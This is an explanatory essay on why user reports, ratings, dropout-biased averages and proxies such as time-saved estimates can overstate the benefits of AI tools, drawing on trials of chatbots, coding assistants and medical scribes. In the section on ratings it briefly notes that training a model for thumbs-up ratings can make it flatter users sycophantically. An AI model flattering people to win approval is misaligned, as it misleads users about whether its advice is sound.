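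These experiments used AI that did nothing, but Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used six real language models from the GPT and Claude families in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Each of the 162 participants read a page introducing a model, then worked with one on an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms. For a third of them, the page described a better model than the one they got, and for another third, a worse one.

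Before starting, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who expected the worse one. The gap narrowed with use but remained at the end of the session. The quality of the finished work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

Changes in people's opinions were associated with whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two rating scales. The coefficients for the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, neither significant. A noisy measure of quality may explain part of this difference. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

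Response shift could explain some of the remaining gap. People who think they are using an old model may call it intelligent by the standards of old models. They may also have a higher or lower opinion of the model itself, and a rating doesn't show whether their standards or their opinion changed. At the end of a study, researchers can ask users to rate again how they were at the start, so that both ratings use the same standards, but the new rating of the start then depends on memory.

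Overselling a model can make a before-after change look worse. In this experiment, ratings fell during the session among people whose model had been oversold and rose among those whose model had been undersold. If a developer compares users' first impressions with later ones, the difference will partly reflect how it marketed the model.

### The digital placebo estimate

*Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 randomised trials of mental health apps, with 5,311 participants. The control groups used a sham product, such as an app with the therapeutic exercises removed or replaced by neutral material. The pooled estimate of the placebo effect on anxiety was g = 0.28 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38), which fell to 0.24 after adjustment for unpublished trials.

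This figure is the within-group change among people who used the sham app, so it includes regression to the mean and natural recovery as well as any effect of expectation. Isolating the effect of expectation would require comparing a sham app with no app.

The same team was more careful about this in a second meta-analysis, *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026). It pooled 30 trials with 5,680 participants and found that PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.44 with a sham (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), and by 0.69 in trials of people with psychiatric disorders. The researchers write that they cannot separate this improvement from the natural course of depression because they had no untreated groups for comparison. Groups with higher scores at the start improved more, and the researchers acknowledge that regression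 to the mean could partly explain this.

Subtracting the 0.23 improvement in Tong and colleagues' waitlist groups from the 0.44 leaves about 0.2 as the effect of having an app and believing in it. The comparison is rough because the trials differed in length and in the severity of participants' symptoms, and the shams were imperfect. Six of the 30 shams contained some active treatment, either a weaker version of the real one or an unrelated one, which could make the placebo effect look too large. In nine trials the participants were not blinded, so some may have known they had the sham and expected little from it.

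These results are a useful benchmark even though they don't cleanly separate the effect of expectations from other causes of improvement. If users of a new chatbot improve by 0.3 or 0.4 in a before-after study, they have improved about as much as people given a sham in other trials.

### The METR trial of coding tools

It is hard to check people's reports that their mental health has improved, but researchers can compare people's beliefs about how fast they work with the time their tasks take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a randomised trial of coding tools from early 2025.

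In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed regularly to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, most of which would take up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks, with equal probability. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces would not count as working faster.

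When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided training and subscriptions, paid the developers $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 40% longer. After the study, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

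The developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. By the trial's estimate, a task that needs 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe that the task would otherwise have taken 119/0.8, or about 149 minutes, which is about 50% longer than it would really have taken.

These developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts correlated with actual task times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The trial's main result also relies on their own records of how long they spent on each task. They misjudged how their times with and without AI compared, which they had no direct way to observe. If their hopes had also biased the time records, the AI tasks would probably have looked shorter, so that kind of bias is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown.

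Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, although the trial did not test this.

The slowdown was measured among developers who knew their projects extremely well and used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising it to other settings or future systems, and METR redesigned the experiment in February 2026. The 19% figure therefore doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed. Developers' error about how long a task would have taken without AI is less tied to particular tools, since they still don't observe that time when they use a much better AI.

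Earlier trials found that AI saved time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task. AI features cut the time by an estimated 21% or so, although the confidence interval was large. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their own gain at only about 35%, so people can underestimate the benefit too.

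### What workers say about the tools of 2026

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Respondents can report a larger gain in speed than in value without contradicting themselves. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week with AI. In 30 of those hours, the researcher does work that would have taken 45 hours without it. In the other 10, the researcher builds data dashboards, most of which nobody would have built without AI. The dashboards would have taken 75 hours by hand, but are only as useful as 10 hours of ordinary work. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is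 3 times as fast. But that output is worth only 55 hours of ordinary work, or about 1.4 times as much as before.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of even the value estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work.

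METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of another two. One person seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge.

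The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents' answers to the different questions were broadly consistent, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Looking back, the median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial that found a slowdown was under way. The trial studied different people and used a different measure, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the slowdown makes the respondents' recollection harder to trust.

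The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This suggests people mean what they say about its value, which is slight evidence against a demand effect. It doesn't rule out a mistaken counterfactual, because people who overestimate the benefit would also offer too much for it. METR considers this evidence weak, partly because the choice was hypothetical and an AI model estimated the salaries.

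None of this shows that the true gain is small. METR does not find averages this high implausible, and the tools had improved a lot since the 2025 trial. METR recommends getting more grounded answers in future by asking managers or productivity researchers about the people they work with.

### Doctors and students

The same problem appears outside software. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews evidence on AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved an average of 5 minutes per encounter. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, DAX cut the time spent on notes by 1.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A competitor, Nabla, cut it by 9.5%, a modest but real benefit.

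The advertised saving may have covered more than time spent on notes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. The trial therefore measured the benefit of having access to a scribe, which could be smaller than the benefit in visits where physicians used one.

In another study that Lobentanzer describes, 86.5% of 252 physicians thought that a scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. Greater use was associated with a small saving, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each 10-percentage-point increase, so many of them may have been right that it saved them time. But physicians who perceived a reduction were no more likely than the others to have had one, so a hospital could not use their impressions to work out whom the scribe was helping.

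Learning is harder to judge than time, because much of the benefit is supposed to come later. In a randomised trial in higher education, students who used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while the comparison group scored 68.5%. Students who get through the material easily have little reason to suspect that they will remember less of it.

In a review of selected studies, Lobentanzer concludes that expectations of AI systematically exceed results. The studies show large gaps in several fields, but because they are a selection, they don't show how often such gaps occur. In one of them, the Upwork trial, users expected too little.

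### Whether a placebo benefit is still a benefit

Relief from distress is real even if it comes from a person's belief in a chatbot. Kosch and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where patients can get real relief from a sham treatment. This is a good argument when the outcome is felt distress, because it would be odd to discount the improvement of people who are sleeping better and worrying less.

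Improvement from a placebo effect can count as a benefit only if it is real. Someone who wants to please the researchers, or who has begun to use the scale differently, may report less distress but be as distressed as before. Their questionnaire score could be the same as that of someone who improved because they expected to, so a lower score doesn't establish a placebo benefit.

Relief through expectation also doesn't show that this particular product is worth choosing. In the invented trial from earlier, chatbot users improved by 4 points and the comparison group by 2.5. Suppose the comparison group was on a waitlist, and a third group improved by 4 points with a simple relaxation app that people believed in just as much. The chatbot's 1.5-point benefit over waiting could be real, but the relaxation app would provide it too. The app might also cost less, collect fewer private details and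 be unable to give bad advice in a crisis. This is why medical researchers expect a treatment to do better than a placebo.

Errors about speed and learning are different, because believing in the benefit does not produce it. If a team thinks AI cuts its time by 20% when AI actually adds 19%, the team will schedule 80 hours for a job that used to take 100, and the job will take 119. A student who wrongly feels well prepared may stop studying too soon. Developers might still prefer to work with AI because it is less tiring, even when it is slower. That benefits them, but an employer who is paying for faster work does not get faster work.

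## Dropout and the users who remain

The final averages in the Wayhaven trial exclude the nine of its 50 students who did not answer the last survey. Many studies lose a larger share. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials of mental health chatbots and found that 22% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete the final assessment. Deployed products probably lose more people, because trials make more effort to keep them involved. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease*, a 2020 meta-analysis, found an average dropout rate of 43%, with higher rates in real-world use than in well-supported trials.

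"Dropout" can mean that a person stops using the product or that they stop answering the study's questions. Someone who deletes an app in the first week but fills in the final questionnaire still counts towards the average. The bias comes from people who don't answer, and they are often the same people who stopped using the product. Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018), in *Wish You Were Here*, studied 820 people in trials of five-lesson online therapy. Only 4% of those who finished every lesson didn't answer the final questionnaire, compared with 75% of those who did just one. People who didn't answer had also been more depressed at the start, with an average PHQ-9 score of 13.9, compared with 11.9 for people who completed every survey.

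Someone who found a chatbot useless may not want to spend ten minutes answering questions about it, and someone whose depression has worsened may not have the energy. A grateful user may answer out of goodwill. All of this makes the average result look better than it is. But some people leave because they feel well and no longer need the product, which makes the average look worse.

### An example with 1,000 users

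Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, all with a PHQ-9 score of 15. Six weeks later, half have improved by 6 points and half have not changed. The developer sends everyone a questionnaire, and 60% of the people who improved answer it, but only 20% of the others do.

| | Everyone | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved by 6 points | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Did not change | 500 | 100 | 400 |
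| Average improvement | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The completers improved by 4.5 points on average, but the true average is 3. The error is the proportion of people missing multiplied by the difference in average improvement between those who answered and those who didn't, or 0.6 × (4.5 − 2.0) = 1.5 points. A low response rate therefore doesn't bias the average by itself, and if 40% of each half had answered, the developer would have got the right average from the same number of replies. High retention limits the error even when the missing people are very different. In the Spring Health pilot, where 5% were missing, a difference of 2.5 points would shift the average by about 0.1.

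The 1.5-point error comes on top of regression to the mean and natural recovery, which could account for all of the other 3 points.

Dropout can also hide a benefit. If 20% of the people who improved had answered, compared with 60% of the others, those who answered would have shown an improvement of 1.5 points, half the true figure. This could happen with a sleep app that people delete once they are sleeping well. Similarly, a trial that requires developers to work without AI will lose those who refuse, and they may be the ones AI helps most.

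### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the gaps. Data are *missing completely at random* if the cause is unrelated to how people are doing, as when a server fault deletes a random batch of replies.

Data are *missing at random* if answering depends only on things the study has recorded, so that among people with the same records, those who answer are doing about as well as those who don't. The name is misleading, because people who did one lesson may still be far less likely to answer than people who did five.

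Data are *missing not at random* if answering still depends on the missing scores themselves, even among people with the same records.

The same dropout can fall into different categories depending on what the developer recorded. In the example, everyone starts at 15, so baseline scores can't predict who will improve, and the data are missing not at random. If the app had also collected a mood rating from everyone in week five, and that rating separated the people who were improving from the rest, the data would be missing at random, because answering is unrelated to the amount of change within each half. The developer could then correct the average change by counting each improver who answered 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times and each other respondent 1/0.2 = 5 times. This restores the 500 people in each half and gives an average of 3.

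A developer can't tell from its data which of these two situations it is in, because they differ only in the missing scores.

### Why comparing people at the start is not enough

Researchers often check whether dropout has biased their results by comparing the baseline scores of people who stayed and people who left. The North Carolina Department of Transportation gave 175 employees eight weeks of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed them before and after. All 175 answered the first survey, but only 133 answered the second.

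The researchers compared four ratings that these 133 people gave in the first survey with those of the 42 who dropped out. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or easy to use they expected Copilot to be, in their intention to use it or in their trust in it. The researchers concluded that dropout was "largely random rather than systematic".

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the employees gave those ratings before they had used Copilot in the pilot. Two people with equally high hopes would give identical baseline ratings, even if one later found Copilot useless and ignored the second survey while the other loved it and answered. In the 1,000-user example, a baseline comparison would also show no difference, although the completers' average is 50% too high.

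Among the 124 people in the final analysis, rated usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. (The team had also removed nine people who gave the same answer to every question in one of the surveys, some of whom may have been satisfied on every point.) If the 42 missing employees had lowered their ratings by a full point, the average fall would have been 0.42 points instead of 0.23. If they had raised their ratings by about 0.7, there would have been no fall. The baseline comparison doesn't rule out either possibility.

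Completers and dropouts can look similar at baseline even when dropout rates differ widely between groups. *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety* reports a 2026 randomised trial of a course of short videos. Of the people assigned to the course, 36% dropped out, compared with 8% of the control group. Because assignment was random, a gap this large almost certainly means that something about the course made people leave. Yet completers and dropouts did not differ significantly at baseline on most measures.

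In small studies, comparing the baseline measures of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed can detect only large differences. *Deprexis for Veteran Depression*, a 2026 pilot of an online programme, lost 4 of its 19 participants and treated the lack of significant baseline differences as a sign that dropout was unrelated to the severity of their symptoms. Those four would have had to differ greatly from the other 15 to produce a significant result.

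It is still worth comparing the baseline data of users who dropped out with those of users who stayed, because a clear difference is a warning that dropout may have biased the results. But as *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) points out, baseline data are less likely to be informative about chance events, such as a sudden illness.

### Dropout in trials with a comparison group

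Dropout can also bias the comparison in a randomised trial. In their review, Jabir and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were 1.22 times as high in chatbot groups as in control groups in trials of up to eight weeks (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.50), and 1.33 times as high in longer trials. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, found average dropout of 28.0% in app groups and 23.7% in comparison groups across 169 trials. They rated only 47% of the trials as having a low risk of bias from dropout. Even if dropout rates were equal, the comparison could be biased, because a chatbot group might lose its unhappiest members while a waitlist loses people who have recovered.

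Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, randomly assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to a chatbot or a telephone hotline staffed by nurses. All 62 people in the chatbot group answered the questionnaire afterwards, but only 41 of the 62 in the hotline group did, and the analysis included only those who answered. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 1.45 points with the chatbot, which was statistically significant, and by 0.71 with the hotline, which was not. The difference between the groups, about 0.75 points, was not significant (p = 0.38), and neither was the difference for anxiety, yet the researchers concluded that the chatbot can reduce short-term anxiety and depression compared with the hotline.

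Dropout makes even that difference hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues write that people in the chatbot group typically needed more than one follow-up attempt before they answered, so the chatbot average includes hard-to-reach people, while the hotline average may not. If the 21 missing people had improved by 2.9 points on average, the two groups would have done equally well. If they had not changed, the chatbot's lead would have grown to about 1 point. The team collected no demographic data, so it couldn't check whether the missing people differed in age or education.

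Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) dealt with uneven dropout more carefully in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial that compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and the therapy chatbot group also lost more people from the study. The team therefore based its main analysis on everyone in their randomly assigned group. This approach, called intention to treat, avoids comparing a product's most persistent users with everyone in the control group. Depression fell more with either chatbot than with none (d = 0.47 and 0.44). Intention to treat does not supply the missing follow-up scores, though, and the team's statistical model relies on those scores being missing at random.

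### The Althea study

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested whether an AI fact-checking assistant leaves people better at checking claims on their own. They randomly assigned 640 people to one of two versions of the assistant or to unrelated news. People using the assistant judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% in the news group. Ten days later, the two assistant groups scored 59% and 61% on new claims without the assistant, and the news group scored 61%. Between 25% and 33% of people in each group did not return for this test.

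The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims using whatever websites and tools they normally used. In this group, 54% dropped out, about twice the rate in the other groups. The group's average score was 73.2% in the first session and 77.1% ten days later, an apparent gain of 3.9 points. But the people who came back had scored 75.8% in the first session, so their scores rose by only 1.3 points, which was not a significant change. The rest of the apparent gain, about two thirds of it, arose because the people who dropped out had lower scores on average.

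Churina and colleagues noticed this and corrected the baseline. A standard test would not have detected it, because the people who left had scored 71.0% in the first session, and the difference between that and 75.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The difference was still large enough to produce most of the apparent gain.

Even with the corrected baseline, it is unclear how this group compares with the others. Its returning members scored 77% on the new claims, against 59% to 61% for the other groups, but the members who didn't return might have done badly. The researchers calculated that those members would need to have averaged 43% to 48% to cancel the advantage. That would be a steep drop from 71%, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the researchers recruited this group separately, so it may have differed from the others from the start.

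### Why heavier users improve more

Developers may also cite greater improvement among the heaviest users as evidence that a product works. Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, found this pattern among 6,701 patients of an Australian online clinic. Depression scores fell by 49% among patients who completed all five modules and by 29% among those who completed one.

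When users who complete more of a course improve more, the cause may be a dose effect, in which more treatment produces more improvement, but feeling better can also cause people to keep going. Suppose a course does nothing, and half of its 1,000 users improve by 6 points on their own while the other half stay the same. If 70% of the improving users and 30% of the others finish the course, the finishers improve by 4.2 points on average and the quitters by 1.8. The course then appears to have a dose effect of 2.4 points, even if every user answers the final questionnaire.

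Motivation or circumstances can produce the same pattern. Someone determined to get better may finish the modules, but also start exercising and see a doctor. Someone with a calmer life may find it easier both to recover and to do the homework.

Missing data further weaken the comparison. In the Australian clinic, only about 25 of the 513 patients who completed just one module (about 5%) answered the final survey, and they may not be typical of those who quit.

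Randomly varying how much people engage gives better evidence. In the Althea study, one version of the assistant led people through the evidence, and the other gave a verdict at the start. People with the guided version used an average of 4.0 of the five checking strategies, compared with 3.1 for the other version. Ten days later, their accuracy was 0.7 points higher, with a confidence interval from 7.8 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The extra engagement brought no clear benefit, though the interval is wide and the versions differed in other ways.

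### Finding or estimating the missing scores

The most direct remedy is to contact the people who left. In the 1,000-user example, the developer can phone a random sample of 60 instead of all 600. If all 60 answer, it will find an average improvement of about 2 points. Combining that with the 4.5-point average among the 400 who stayed gives an estimated average for all 1,000 users of 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 3.0 points.

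People who have quit are usually hard to reach. In the 2018 study of online therapy, 138 people did not respond at the end of treatment, and the team managed to survey 55 of them three months later. Their average PHQ-9 depression score was 8.11. A model that treated missing people like everyone else had predicted 5.93, while one that adjusted for their baseline scores and the number of lessons they had completed predicted 7.47.

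Karin and colleagues take the closeness of 7.47 to 8.11 as evidence against the data being missing not at random. But this evidence comes from the 55 people who eventually replied, and the other 83 may have been doing worse. The team found no baseline characteristic that distinguished the two groups, the same kind of reassurance the transport department's researchers relied on.

When researchers can't reach the people who dropped out, they often use multiple imputation. They fill in each missing score with a plausible value, based on people with similar records who answered. They repeat this many times with different values, analyse each completed dataset and combine the results, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty about the missing scores.

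Standard multiple imputation assumes the data are missing at random, and its results depend on which variables it uses. In the Australian clinic, patients who answered had an average PHQ-9 score of 6.3 after treatment. Imputation using baseline depression gave the missing patients an average of 7.6. Adding the number of modules completed raised it to 8.8, which would put the average for all patients at about 7.2. In the 1,000-user example, imputation from baseline scores alone would give the missing users an average improvement of 4.5 points and reproduce the error.

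### Worst-case bounds

A developer can also calculate how far the missing scores could move the result. If all 600 missing users had ended at 0, the lowest possible PHQ-9 score, they would have improved by 15 points, and the average improvement across all users would be 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 15 = 10.8. If they had all ended at 27, the highest possible score, they would have worsened by 12 points, and the average improvement would be 0.4 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 12 = −5.4.

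These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why people left, but a range from 5.4 points worse to 10.8 points better is too wide to be useful. If only 5% were missing, the range would be less than 1.4 points wide.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the developer assumes that every missing user changed by between 0 and 6 points, the average change must be between 1.8 and 5.4. The lower limit also results from assuming that nobody who left had changed. That assumption was far too pessimistic for the 55 people whom Karin and colleagues reached, since it would have put their average at 13.75 instead of 8.11. It also isn't always cautious in a trial. In Hong Kong, it would have increased the chatbot's lead because the hotline group lost more people.

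The economist David Lee proposed a method for randomised trials that usually gives narrower bounds. In the Hong Kong trial, all 62 chatbot users answered afterwards, but only about two thirds of the hotline users did. Because users were assigned at random, about 21 of the chatbot users would probably not have answered if given the hotline. Nobody knows which 21, but removing those who improved most gives the lowest possible estimate of the chatbot's advantage, and removing those who improved least gives the highest.

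If changes in PHQ-9 scores were roughly normally distributed, these bounds would run from about 1.6 points in the hotline's favour to 3.1 points in the chatbot's, before allowing for chance variation in such a small sample. They apply only to people who would have answered the follow-up questionnaire whichever service they used.

Lee bounds also assume that the treatment doesn't make some people more willing to answer and others less willing. This is easy to accept in the Hong Kong study, because everyone in the chatbot group answered. It is less plausible for a chatbot that some people love and others find irritating.

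The bounds are much tighter when groups lose similar shares of people. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment on positive feedback at a question-and-answer site. The experiment lost 32.8% of its control group and 28.5% of the group that got the most feedback, so Lee's method would remove only about 6% of the remaining cases in the feedback group, and the results held up. A before-after study can't use the method because it has no second group whose dropout rate could be used to calculate how many people to remove.

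## Ratings, usage and output as substitutes for benefit

Even a study with a control group and no dropout can measure something other than what users care about. Finding out whether an assistant improves people's lives takes months and costs money, so developers often rely on proxies such as thumbs-up ratings, repeat visits, hours saved or the amount of work produced. These are easier to measure, and developers expect them to rise and fall with the real outcome.

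A proxy can predict an outcome well until an intervention changes the proxy directly. Students who get more practice problems right usually do better in the exam, because both results depend on how well they understand the material. An AI that supplies the answers raises practice scores without adding any understanding. A randomised trial that measured only practice scores would correctly show that the AI raised them, but it wouldn't help predict exam results. To rely on a proxy, a developer needs evidence that the outcome improves when the assistant improves the proxy, not just that the two are correlated among ordinary users.

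### Ratings and momentary relief

People press a thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer. By then they can tell whether the answer is clear and friendly, but often not whether the advice will work. Someone who wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel may give the top rating to a sycophantic answer. If a developer trains a model to earn higher ratings, the ratings may rise partly because the model flatters people more.

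Surveys give people more time to think, but respondents are still volunteers. When Anthropic surveyed users of its model Claude, the average rating corresponded to "substantially more productive", and only 3% reported a neutral or negative effect. Another 42% gave no clear indication. Anthropic notes that active users willing to take a survey may be more likely than others to report gains.

For a mental health app, mood is closer to what users want. *Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 5,549 users of Yuna, an AI coach that employers offer to their staff. Three of the four researchers work for a company that Yuna pays to act as its scientific team. Users had to rate their mood and stress on sliders before each session, and could do so again afterwards. The app stored each rating as a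 number from 0 to 1, where higher meant worse mood or more stress.

Mood and stress ratings both improved by about 0.1 during a session (d = 0.55 for mood and 0.56 for stress). But users skipped the second rating in 75% of sessions, and without a control group, we can't tell how many people would have calmed down anyway during the roughly 20 minutes a session lasted.

McAlister and colleagues looked for lasting change by checking whether the 1,838 people with repeated sessions started later sessions in a better mood. Each additional session was associated with an improvement of just 0.0002 in starting mood. At that rate, starting mood would take 500 sessions to improve by 0.1, the typical improvement within one session. Almost all the relief people felt had gone by the next time they opened the app. The researchers call the change between sessions small, and acknowledge that it could have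 occurred because people who responded well were more likely to return.

This doesn't show that Yuna has no lasting benefit, because people may open the app mainly when they feel bad. If it reduced such a person's bad evenings from four a week to one, they would still feel bad at the start of each session, so their starting ratings would stay the same. Ratings collected on a fixed day each week, whether or not the person had used the app, could detect the improvement.

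### Retention and usage

Judged by usage, the person whose bad evenings became rarer would also seem to benefit less, because their sessions would fall from four a week to one. Similarly, a tutoring company loses a user when a student masters the subject. Other people may keep using a product out of habit or because their employer requires it.

About 62% of Yuna's users had only one session. They may have got what they needed or found the app useless, and usage records don't show which. The average of 3.4 sessions per user is misleading because a minority of heavy users raised it, while the median was one. McAlister and colleagues suggest that such varied use means Yuna may suit diverse needs, but it is equally consistent with most people not finding the app worth a second visit.

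Retention is still useful for ruling out a benefit. A skills course that hardly anyone opens twice probably hasn't taught its users much. Retention is better evidence of benefit when people can easily tell whether a tool works and are free to stop using it. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so even experienced professionals may keep using a tool for a benefit they aren't getting.

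### Time saved, as estimated by a model

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used Claude to estimate, for 100,000 of its conversations with users, how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. In the most extreme example, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development work that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

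The method can cover far more kinds of work than a trial can. However, the model guesses both the counterfactual and the time spent, and moderate errors in these guesses can change the result completely. Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it:

| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 90 | 18 | 80% |
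| The task would really have taken half as long | 45 | 18 | 60% |
| The user later spends 30 minutes checking and fixing the work | 90 | 48 | 47% |
| Both | 45 | 48 | −7% |

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates in two ways. First, it changed the wording of the question and found that the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude is consistent, but consistent estimates can all be wrong by the same amount. Second, it gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real software tasks for which developers had recorded their time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

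That is a respectable result for a model given so little information about each project. But the correlation would be the same if Claude doubled every estimate, so it can't detect an error that affects all tasks equally. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate, particularly on short tasks, though it underestimated long ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the estimates for the conversations, and that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings.

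A later edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) added an estimate of whether Claude had succeeded at each task. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, allowing for failures roughly halved the company's forecast of productivity gains. The original forecast was 1.8% a year for the US economy. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and a transcript may not show that a user threw the work away the next day. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had previously been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first findings from a user survey launched in April. Survey answers have the same problems as other self-reports.

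METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, with GPT-5 as the judge. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR then compared the judge's estimates of the time needed without AI with 34 staff estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were longer. An error of that size is enough to produce the second row of the table. The staff's figures were also guesses, so this check doesn't compare the judge's estimates with measured time.

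METR treats the speedups as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff had become, because people choose AI for tasks where they expect it to help and take on extra work that AI makes easy. In one person's sample, such extra work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI. METR proposes testing the method against a randomised trial, which could show whether a model's estimates match the measured effect.

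### Volume of output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the main codebase.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a rise of 109%. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate was a gain of 46%, but developers chose when and how much to use AI, and some other methods gave smaller effects.

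The target itself could have inflated the number of pull requests, because developers can easily split one change into two. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He and colleagues found little sign of such inflation. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did.

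The researchers write that these checks don't show the value of the added code. A developer who introduces a bug and then fixes it adds two pull requests to the count and may leave the product no better. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold, and the team couldn't tell how many fixed faults in new AI-written code. But in the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

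Meanwhile, people reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so this is less reassuring when fewer people read the code.

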